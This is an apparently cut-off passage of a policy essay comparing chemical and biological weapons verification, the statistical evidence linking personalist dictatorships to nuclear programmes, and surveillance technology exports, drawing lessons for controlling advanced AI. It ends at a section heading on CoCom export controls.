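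In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States accused them of breaking the treaty but had no right to inspect the site. Some American scientists found the meat story plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. When Meselson's team was finally able to work in the city in 1992, it mapped where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Meselson and colleagues published this evidence in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

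Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. After these governments complained, the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts offered innocent explanations, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for medicine and left convinced that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued after the treaty came into force, and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to exchange visits, but the visits ended within a few years without any Western access to Russia's military biological laboratories. Russian officials have since resumed denying that the programme was offensive.

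The 1991 visits are the best evidence that inspections would have made a difference. The experts needed only a few days at each site, but Pasechnik had told them where to go and what to look for. Without such a source, inspectors would have faced a huge number of laboratories and drug factories, nearly all of them doing legitimate work.

### The failed protocol

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections. By 2001 the draft ran to about 200 pages. States would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. A new organisation would have visited a random selection of these sites and investigated suspected violations.

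In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and further attempts to repair it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, because a state could hide illegal work at an undeclared site or pass it off as legitimate research. He also argued that visits could expose American biodefence work and the secrets of drug companies, which had lobbied against routine visits. The US government also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, because Iran, China and several developing countries wanted to use it against the Australia Group.

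European governments and other supporters accepted that the visits would miss things, but thought they would still make cheating riskier and give honest states a way to answer suspicions. Critics added that American negotiators had themselves insisted on some of the limits that made the visits weak. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that US agencies had been doing secret biodefence research, which included building a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The US government considered this work defensive and legal, but it would probably not have accepted that explanation if inspectors had found a similar plant in Iran.

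Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members created a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports slow progress. By the end of August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text of a report. But nothing is final until they agree on all of it, and any state can block the report because the group works by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. Some importing countries still want a way to challenge refused export licences, which has been in dispute for decades.

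The group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and it reports to a conference of all members in 2027. Even if the group succeeds, the treaty will not gain inspectors. The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to help poorer members, and a further working group to discuss compliance and verification. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has tried to hurry delegates by citing reports that AI has designed viruses not found in nature. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding".

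### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. Like the biological treaty, it defines a weapon by its purpose, so it covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. It also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go.

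| Schedule | What it covers | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin and mustard, and close precursors, with very few peaceful uses | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Chemicals with some commercial uses, mostly in modest amounts | Plants declare them above a threshold of 1 kg to 1 tonne a year; inspectors give 48 hours' notice |
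| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year and are open to inspection above 200 tonnes; inspectors give 120 hours' notice |

States must also declare some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because those plants could switch to making more dangerous ones. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, since water companies and manufacturers use so much of it, but a state that uses it as a weapon still violates the treaty.

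On a routine visit, inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with its declaration, and sometimes take samples. They mainly look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. A visit to a Schedule 3 plant lasts at most a day.

Companies worried that such visits would reveal their processes to competitors. Vaynman and Volpe describe two things that reassured them. A site may "manage access", for example by locking documents in a safe or covering equipment unrelated to the inspection. Chemical companies were also used to safety and environmental inspectors, and they helped diplomats write rules to protect commercial secrets. The OPCW can set its analytical instruments to identify only the chemicals relevant to the treaty, so inspectors do not learn what else is in a sample.

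Routine visits cover only declared plants, but a member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, though it can limit inspectors' access, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. No state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that did would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a demand for an inspection in return. The United States weakened the system further in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

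### The stockpiles that states declared

Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it held by Russia and the United States. Inspectors watched as the states burned or neutralised the chemicals. Members were supposed to finish by 2007, but safe destruction was slow and expensive. OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. VOA notes that this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire category of declared weapons of mass destruction.

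Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, but in March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Inspectors are unlikely to find the small amount of nerve agent needed for a murder, but they have a much better chance of finding the thousands of tonnes an army would need for a war. OPCW members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

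### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks to avoid American air strikes (Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*). It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). By the following summer, despite the civil war, ships had taken about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals out of the country for destruction.

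President Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. Inspectors found traces of chemicals missing from its list, and its officials kept changing their account. From 2014, the OPCW told governments that it could not confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) also describes later attacks, with sarin in Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and with chlorine in Douma in 2018. The United States responded to both with air strikes. Syria and Russia denied that Assad's forces were responsible.

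In late 2017 Russia used its veto to end the work of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. But the OPCW's members can act without unanimity. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify perpetrators itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could have blocked both decisions under the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members customarily decide by consensus. Neither decision, however, made Assad give up his hidden weapons.

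Assad's fall in December 2024 changed much more than the votes had. Syria's representative told the Security Council that by June 2026 the new government had arranged 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents (United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In May, inspectors had found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 ground-launched munitions, and detained 18 people, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs (L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*).

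After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that the strikes had made it harder to trace what remained, and he does not expect Syria ever to produce a completely accurate declaration. Russia insists that the OPCW compromised itself long ago and wants the finds re-examined. Even so, the finds confirm that the inspectors were right to withhold their approval for more than a decade.

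### Who decides what scientists may publish

Both treaties allow peaceful research, even when its results could help someone make a weapon. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic, and the US National Institutes of Health funded both teams.

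They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Board members feared that a terrorist might copy the work or that the virus might escape from a laboratory. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The journals were willing to omit the details if the government found a way to share them with scientists who needed them, but it never did.

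A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The next month the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months.

The board could only advise, and in the United States the journals' editors made the final choice. The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier. It ruled that sending the paper to an American journal was an export of controlled technology, so he had to apply for a licence, which he did under protest. The government granted it but could have refused. By then the experiments were over and other scientists had seen the results, so even a refusal might not have kept them secret.

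The US government has since tried to intervene earlier, mainly by choosing which experiments to fund. It paused funding in 2014 for some "gain-of-function" studies, which give a pathogen new abilities, and replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews in 2017. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before. His order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until new rules were ready. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for writing those rules. Funding conditions also have little effect on privately funded laboratories. A separate American law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens to register and admit inspectors, whoever pays for the work, but it regulates possession and safety more than the choice of experiment.

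### What inspectors explain and what they don't

The chemical treaty has the better record. Its inspectors saw eight states destroy their declared weapons, whereas no outsider checked whether the Soviet Union had destroyed its biological weapons. Inspectors also gave other governments an independent reason to doubt Assad. When the United States accused the Soviet Union over Sverdlovsk, it could offer only its own intelligence, which many people didn't believe.

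The two treaties also differ in the industries and weapons they cover and in when they were negotiated. By the 1990s, chemical companies made mature products under close regulation and had fewer secrets to lose than biotechnology companies, which were competing over new discoveries. Inspectors could count the huge stockpiles of chemical weapons, but a biological weapons programme may keep almost no stockpile. The Soviet Union refused inspections in 1972 and accepted them for chemical weapons in 1987, under Gorbachev. Soviet leaders would almost certainly have rejected the chemical treaty's inspections if diplomats had proposed them fifteen years earlier.

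The biological treaty may also have achieved more than the Soviet violation suggests. CBW Events gives it part of the credit for keeping biological weapons less widespread than many people had feared. Their limited military value probably helped as well, because they work slowly and may infect the army that uses them. Armies are unlikely to show similar restraint over a technology they badly want, with or without inspectors.

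The Soviet Union kept tens of thousands of people working on a secret programme for almost two decades, partly because the state owned the laboratories, censored the press and could imprison anyone who talked. A democracy would have found this much harder, though the United States did run a large secret programme before 1969, when no treaty yet forbade it.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious sect in democratic Japan, released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto the previous summer. The sect had plenty of money and trained scientists, and bought what it needed through its own companies. It had also tried to use biological weapons several times, without killing anyone. These failures suggest that biological weapons required more skill than its scientists had, a barrier that better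 tools could lower.

Japan's open society produced clues about Aum's sarin, but the police did not act on them in time. People living near Aum's compound had complained of strange fumes in July 1994, and a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that police had found chemical traces of sarin nearby. The police were wary of raiding a religious organisation, and Japan had no law specifically against making sarin. Aum learned of a planned raid and attacked two days before it was due. Japan had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, but the treaty was not yet in force, and its inspectors would not have visited an undeclared plant. The treaty also requires every member to make chemical weapons a crime for its own people, which might have helped more than inspections. Japan passed such a law within three weeks of the attack.

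## Regime type and misuse: the statistical evidence

Individual cases can support either side of an argument about which governments deserve trust. The Soviet Union secretly developed germ weapons, but Aum Shinrikyo carried out its attacks in democratic Japan. Political scientists have looked for stronger evidence by comparing many countries over many years. They have mostly studied nuclear weapons, because historians know fairly well which governments tried to build them and when. Seeking nuclear weapons is only a rough proxy for misuse, since a government may want them to deter an invasion. Economists have since gathered data on something closer to misuse, the Chinese police's use of face recognition to control protest.

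### Democracies and dictatorships

In theory, democracy could make a country either less or more likely to seek nuclear weapons. An elected government finds it harder to hide a weapons programme, and citizens can campaign against one, as they did in Japan and parts of Europe. But nuclear weapons have been popular in India, Pakistan and France, so politicians competing for votes may have a reason to build them.

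Early statistical studies found little difference between democracies and dictatorships in nuclear proliferation. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, linked the spread of nuclear weapons to economic development, external threats, lack of great-power protection and weak ties to the world economy. They found no clear effect of democracy, as measured by the widely used Polity index. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke reached the same conclusion in 2007, as did several other researchers. Matthew Kroenig even found that democracies were more likely to seek the bomb. As a partial exception, Steven Miller and Scott Sagan found that democracies kept their promises more reliably once they had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

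### Personalist dictatorships

Christopher Way and Jessica Weeks later argued, in *Making it Personal* (2012), that researchers had been making the wrong comparison because dictators differ too much from one another to share a category. Senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but a personalist dictator fills such posts with relatives and loyalists, who expect to lose power if the dictator does.

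Such a ruler also has a special reason to want nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks distinguish between a country's security and that of the people who run it. A dictator who attacks neighbours and abuses citizens may fear foreign intervention, but a strong army is also dangerous because its generals could stage a coup. To prevent this, Saddam Hussein restricted contact between senior officers so tightly that they could hardly plan or train together. A nuclear programme avoids this problem because scientists build the weapon in secret and are unlikely to stage a coup. The dictator also needs few people's agreement to keep funding it. North Korea's rulers kept paying for their programme in the 1990s while large numbers of people starved.

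Way and Weeks add that these dictators are often narcissists who want the bomb for their own glory. This claim is less convincing because it relies on psychological profiles, mostly written from a distance, of rulers who were already notorious.

To test the argument, Way and Weeks took data on 188 countries from 1946 to 2009 and recorded whether each government was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, dropping countries once they had the bomb. For the years up to 1999, they identified personalist regimes with eight questions from data that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had collected. Some of the questions are about the ruling circle, including whether people needed the leader's favour to get high office, whether the leader chose most members of the top party body, whether that body merely approved the leader's decisions, and whether the successor came from the same family, clan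 or ethnic group. Others are about force, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security services, created new military units or killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers. For later years, they used an update by Joseph Wright.

The answers to these questions can change how a regime is classified. Geddes classified the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao as one-party states. Way and Weeks classify both as personalist, which is reasonable given how completely Stalin and Mao dominated their parties. They do not classify the Soviet Union under Khrushchev or China under Jiang Zemin as personalist, although the same parties were still in power.

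Way and Weeks also left out several variables that earlier researchers had included. Suppose a dictator picks fights with neighbouring countries, and the resulting danger makes nuclear weapons more attractive. A researcher who compares only countries in equal danger will miss this part of the dictator's influence. Way and Weeks give a similar example from economics, where education raises people's earnings partly by getting them into better-paid occupations, so comparing only people in the same occupation hides some of its effect. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, and it can also exaggerate an effect.

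Way and Weeks therefore measured danger by the number of neighbours a country has, which dictators rarely change. Researchers can leave out variables to get the answer they want, but when Way and Weeks used the conventional measures instead, the link with personalist rule became slightly stronger.

### The results

Way and Weeks ran every test twice, using dates from two earlier studies that disagree about when some programmes began and ended.

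| | Singh and Way's dates, updated | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years in which personalist regimes pursued the bomb | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years in which other governments did | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds for personalist regimes, compared with others | 4.95 times as high | 6.11 times as high |
| Programmes started | 17 | 15 |

The odds come from models that adjust for a country's neighbours, wealth, military and industrial resources, and the time since it last pursued the bomb. The models exclude countries whose economies are too small for a nuclear programme. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If an ordinary government has a 2 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, a government with five times the odds has a chance of about 9 percent.

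The size of the effect is uncertain. Simpler models, which control only for neighbours and time, imply odds about 11 times as high with one set of dates and 25 times as high with the other. Way and Weeks explain that the estimates fell mainly because economic data were missing after 2000, when Libya gave up its programme and North Korea completed its own. A few countries in a single decade can therefore more than double the estimate.

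Counting years of pursuit has another drawback. Libya tried from 1970 to 2003 without success and adds 34 years to the personalist total, whereas Britain needed only five years. Personalist regimes might look keener on the bomb simply because they are slower at building it. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the risk that a country without a programme would start one in a given year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

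Here h₀(t) is the underlying risk at time t. Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as its number of neighbours, and each β measures how strongly that characteristic affects the risk. For personalist rule, exp(β) was 2.49 in the first reported model, so personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely as others to start a programme.

Governments rarely start programmes. There were 17 starts in nearly 8,000 country-years, or about one in every 470. If other governments have a 0.2 percent chance of starting a programme in a given year, a personalist regime has about a 0.5 percent chance, or a little under 10 percent over twenty years. Most personalist dictators never start one. If personalist rule made no difference, chance would produce a link this strong between 2 and 9 percent of the time, depending on the model, so the evidence about starting programmes is suggestive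 but not conclusive.

These figures come from a January 2012 draft. In the published article, *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) again conclude that personalist regimes are substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, whichever dates they use. The direction of the finding is therefore more certain than the draft's exact numbers.

### Few programmes and disputed dates

With 15 or 17 programme starts, a few classification decisions can make a large difference. Suppose six of the 17 programmes began under personalist dictators. If another researcher reclassified two of them, the rate for personalist regimes would fall by a third. Such decisions are often debatable. Way and Weeks do not treat Iran as personalist even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though they acknowledge that many scholars would.

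Researchers also disagree about which countries pursued the bomb and when. Singh and Way include Egypt and Libya, while Jo and Gartzke include neither. Jo and Gartzke include Sweden, Romania and Yugoslavia, which Singh and Way treat as having only explored the idea. Iraq's programme ended in 1991, but one list continues it until 1995 and the other until 2002, which overstates how long a personalist dictator pursued the bomb. This error does not explain the link Way and Weeks found between personalist rule and pursuing the bomb, because the link remained when they left Iraq out. It also remained when they left out North Korea, Iran or Libya.

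Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 factors that earlier researchers had considered important and found that only a minority explained past programmes well, and even fewer improved predictions. The tests included whether a factor still mattered in combination with many different sets of other factors, and whether a model built on part of the data could predict the rest. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, welcomed the exercise and agreed that most statistical studies have these problems. A link that survives many checks on past data may still be little help in predicting which country will seek the bomb next.

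The factors behind nuclear programmes may also have changed. Kaplow, in *Research*, describes a 2024 study that built models on data from one period and tested them on others. It found that these factors had shifted since 1945, as the technology became easier to obtain and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Way and Weeks found no sign that the effect of personalist rule had changed over time, but with so few programmes they could have detected only a large change.

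A leader's background may matter as much as the regime. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000. Those who had taken part in a rebellion were more than six times as likely as others to pursue nuclear weapons, even after controlling for regime type and how they came to power. Fuhrmann and Horowitz think former rebels prize independence, distrust allies' promises of protection and are used to taking risks. Mao fits this description, but so does Charles de Gaulle, whom they also count as a former rebel and who led a democracy. Rebels who win power may build personalist regimes, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from the person and how much from the lack of restraints.

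### Starting a programme and finishing it

Democracies have also sought nuclear weapons, and most that seriously tried to build them succeeded. This table uses Singh and Way's updated dates for some of the best-known programmes.

| Country | Government at the start | Years of pursuit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Democracy | 1947–1951 | Bomb in 1952 |
| France | Democracy | 1954–1959 | Bomb in 1960 |
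| Israel | Democracy | 1958–1968 | Bomb in 1969 |
| Australia | Democracy | 1961–1973 | Gave up |
| India | Democracy | 1964–1987 | Bomb in 1988, after a test in 1974 |
| Soviet Union | Personalist (Stalin) | 1945–1948 | Bomb in 1949 |
| China | Personalist (Mao) | 1955–1963 | Bomb in 1964 |
| Libya | Personalist (Gaddafi) | 1970–2003 | Gave up |
| North Korea | Personalist (the Kims) | 1980–2005 | Bomb in 2006 |
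| Iraq | Personalist (Saddam Hussein) | 1982–1995 | Failed |

The United States built the first nuclear bomb before the period these data cover, and it is still the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war. Anyone worried about countries successfully building nuclear weapons would have had good reason to watch democracies.

Jacques Hymans argues that neo-patrimonial dictatorships are bad at finishing nuclear weapons projects. In these regimes, officials owe their jobs to personal ties with the ruler, and formal rules count for little. Personalist rule is different. As Way and Weeks point out, Stalin dominated the Soviet Union but had a large, developed bureaucracy working for him. The Soviet Union built a bomb in about four years, with help from spies in the American programme. A personalist dictator may therefore be capable of completing such a project if the state's bureaucracy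 still works.

Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) summarises Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes, which draws on documents and interviews from both countries. Saddam had divided the Iraqi state into competing parts, and Gaddafi had dismantled much of the Libyan state in pursuit of a "stateless state". Some staff in Libya's programme didn't come to work because of the commute, and others had taken second jobs because their pay was so low. During Libya's conflict with Egypt in 1977, the programme's Egyptian employees in effect went on strike for better conditions.

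Iraq came much closer than Libya to building a nuclear weapon, but Saddam had little idea of how the work was going. The programme's managers concealed failures and delays, and scientists stuck with the technologies they preferred even when these produced nothing. Saddam realised he was not hearing the whole truth but had nobody who could check. His son-in-law even sought sensitive help from abroad, which Saddam had forbidden. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the rulers of Iraq and Libya supervised their programmes too little, because they had weakened the institutions that could have done it for them. She rejects the common view that such programmes fail because dictators interfere in every detail.

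Neither ruler made the bomb his first priority. Saddam invaded Kuwait at a delicate moment in the programme, apparently because he was worried about Iraq's economy. The invasion led to the war and inspections that ended the programme. Braut-Hegghammer explains in War on the Rocks that dictators weaken institutions to stay in power longer, which makes it easy to decide to build a nuclear weapon but difficult to produce one.

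This gives other countries some protection, but not much against a determined ruler. North Korea succeeded after 26 years. The protection is weaker still when a dictator can buy the technology ready-made, as with surveillance systems.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The best statistical evidence on AI and political control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined whether face recognition helps the Chinese government suppress unrest, and whether suppressing unrest helps the companies that make the technology. They combined records of 9,267 protests and similar events from 2014 to 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts issued from 2013 to 2019.

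Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more face recognition, along with the high-resolution cameras it needs, in the quarter after unrest in their area. Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because officials buy most where they expect trouble. Comparing places with many cameras to places with few could therefore make cameras look useless or even harmful. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which officials can't control and which affects how likely people are to protest. In areas that had already invested heavily in face recognition, weather that usually encouraged protest led to less of it than elsewhere.

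The companies also benefited, producing about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a police contract than before, including products for commercial customers. Police contracts bring in money and can give a company access to huge collections of images for training its models. In this industry, government spending on controlling people seems to have funded some innovation, although many economists had expected repression to hold innovation back.

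The unrest data come from news reports, so some of the apparent fall in protest could be a fall in reporting, especially if officials who buy cameras also censor more. Cameras also did not prevent demonstrations against COVID restrictions in several Chinese cities in November 2022, though police used phone data and face recognition to track down participants. Because all the data come from one country, they show that cameras are useful to a government that wants to suppress protest, but not whether a democracy with the same cameras would have behaved differently.

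Newer systems go beyond recognising faces. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Chinese authorities have added AI to censorship, policing, courts and prisons, and how language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages could extend monitoring to people whose speech and writing older software handled poorly. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of Uyghurs' movements. The case shows how a general-purpose model can help with repression through a task as ordinary as drafting a document, though it does not show that anyone built the system.

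### Who buys surveillance technology

A companion study by Beraja and colleagues, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), looks at what happens when China sells these systems abroad. It covers 1,636 AI export deals with 136 importing countries between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies made 215. The gap was wider in face recognition, with 201 Chinese deals and 128 American ones.

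Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and more so in years when they faced unrest. There was no such pattern in American AI exports or in China's exports of other advanced technologies, which suggests that these governments were not simply buying whatever China sold. Their institutions also tended to deteriorate around the time of the purchases, but the timing alone cannot show whether surveillance helped rulers weaken institutions or rulers who were already weakening them bought surveillance.

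*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Steven Feldstein, Carnegie Endowment, 2019) found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies, partly because democracies tend to be richer. Owning the technology is therefore weak evidence of misuse. A city can use cameras to find stolen cars or to identify people at a demonstration, and an outsider could not tell which by counting the cameras.

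Companies in democracies also helped build China's surveillance system. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American technology firms had for years sold surveillance equipment and software to Chinese police, including systems that flagged people as potential threats before they had done anything. A government that restricts a technology to democracies needs to control its own exporters as well as watch its rivals.

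### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then read messages, copy photographs and switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells Pegasus only for fighting terrorism and serious crime, and Israel's defence ministry must license each export.

Both authoritarian and elected governments misused Pegasus spyware. In Mexico, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found attempts to infect the phones of journalists, human rights lawyers and supporters of a tax on sugary drinks. In Poland, one target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's campaign for the 2019 election. Citizen Lab reported in 2022 that Pegasus had targeted or infected the phones of more than 60 people connected with the Catalan independence movement. Spain's government admitted watching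 18 of them, with court approval.

In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (2023), Feldstein and Brian Kot identified 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Since the world has about as many autocracies as democracies, autocracies were roughly one and a half times as likely to buy. The difference is real, but much smaller than the idea that democracies are safe would suggest. Of the 74 governments, 56 had bought from companies in Israel or with ties to it.

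Democracies differed more clearly from autocracies in what happened after the spyware was used. After Poland's opposition won the 2023 election, the new justice minister disclosed in 2024 that state agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people. Some may have been legitimate suspects, and courts had approved much of the surveillance, apparently without knowing how intrusive the software was. Spain dismissed its intelligence chief. The United States put NSO, the maker of Pegasus, on a trade blacklist in 2021, and in 2025 an American court barred the company from targeting WhatsApp users.

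These responses came years after the abuse and depended heavily on outside researchers who could examine the victims' phones. A jury told NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million, but the judge cut the amount to around $4 million. In Poland the main correction required a change of government, which the ruling party could make less likely by spying on its opponents' campaign. Elections and courts make misuse by a democracy easier to discover and punish, but the Pegasus cases give little reason to expect them to prevent it.

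### What carries over to advanced AI

The statistics on nuclear weapons do not apply to AI. Very few countries have tried to build a bomb, but nearly every government wants AI, so wanting it does not set the dangerous ones apart. Assessing the risk from AI requires knowing how governments behave once they have a powerful technology. The nuclear record offers little evidence on this, because only the United States, a democracy, has used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so in 1945, when no other country had them.

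The reasons Way and Weeks give may carry over better to AI. A dictator who wants military power but fears the army should find autonomous weapons at least as attractive as nuclear ones. AI could also help detect coups and demonstrations, against which nuclear weapons are almost useless. The Chinese data fit this reasoning, since officials bought more surveillance when they had more to fear from the public. This supports part of the case for keeping the most powerful systems from personalist dictators. It supports less of the broader case for a democratic lead, because the nuclear studies found no reliable difference between democracies and dictatorships as a whole.

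China is the hardest country to classify. The Communist Party still has a large professional bureaucracy, but Xi Jinping ended the presidency's term limits in 2018, filled the party's top body with allies in 2022 and has since removed many senior generals. Several of the eight questions about personalist rule would now have different answers than they did under Jiang Zemin. Scholars disagree about how far the change has gone. If Way and Weeks are right, the shift toward personalist rule matters, and a researcher who records only that China has been a one-party state since 1949 would miss it.

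Weak institutions would probably hinder a dictator who wanted to develop advanced AI. Besides chips, development requires skilled engineers who could find work elsewhere and managers who report failures honestly. Saddam and Gaddafi had trouble with both even when they had money. Using a finished model is much easier, so personalist regimes are more likely to buy powerful AI than to invent it. They would be less able than most to notice if it was not working as intended, because a ruler like Saddam, who could not audit a few thousand scientists, would struggle to audit an AI system bought from abroad.

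Some of the questions about dictators also apply to others who control these technologies. An elected president or the head of an AI company might personally choose the people who are supposed to restrain them, or push out those who object. Whether they do so would be a better guide to the risk of misuse than the label "democracy" or "private company", and their behavior can change long before the label does.

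### Regime type in twenty years

A country's current regime is a poor guide to who will control its technology later. Argentina and Brazil both began serious nuclear work under military rule in 1978, and both had civilian governments within seven years. South Korea started its programme under a dictatorship in 1970 and held a free presidential election in 1987. Pakistan started its programme under a civilian leader in 1972, and the military took power in a coup five years later.

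A customer's government can also change after a sale. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967, when the Shah was an ally, and American universities later trained Iranian nuclear engineers. The 1979 revolution brought a hostile government to power, which inherited the reactor and many of the engineers. In 1967, an official who considered only whether Iran was friendly would have approved the sale, and one who considered whether it was a democracy would at least have hesitated. Neither official could have known from this who would govern Iran twelve years later.

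Even a low yearly chance of changing regime type adds up. If a country has a 2 percent chance of changing each year, it has about a 33 percent chance of doing so within twenty years (1 − 0.98²⁰). At 4 percent a year, the chance is about 56 percent. These rates are illustrative, and long-established democracies have been much more stable than most governments, but a coalition with dozens of members would have to expect some of them to change. In 2025 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies.

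How much this matters depends on what a country receives. After a coup, a company can cut off access to its model, but nobody can recall weights or trained engineers. Advanced chips fall in between, because they keep working but need spare parts and software updates, and newer chips outperform them within a few years. Judging a buyer by its present government is therefore more defensible for chips than for weights or know-how, if the exporter can find out where the chips go.

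## Export controls on AI chips and what they have achieved

Exporters struggled to find out where sensitive goods ended up long before AI chips were sold. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. CoCom had no treaty behind it. Its members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and a government needed the consent of all the others to allow an exception for a sensitive sale. But each government policed its own exporters, and some did so more diligently than others.

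### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the end of CoCom

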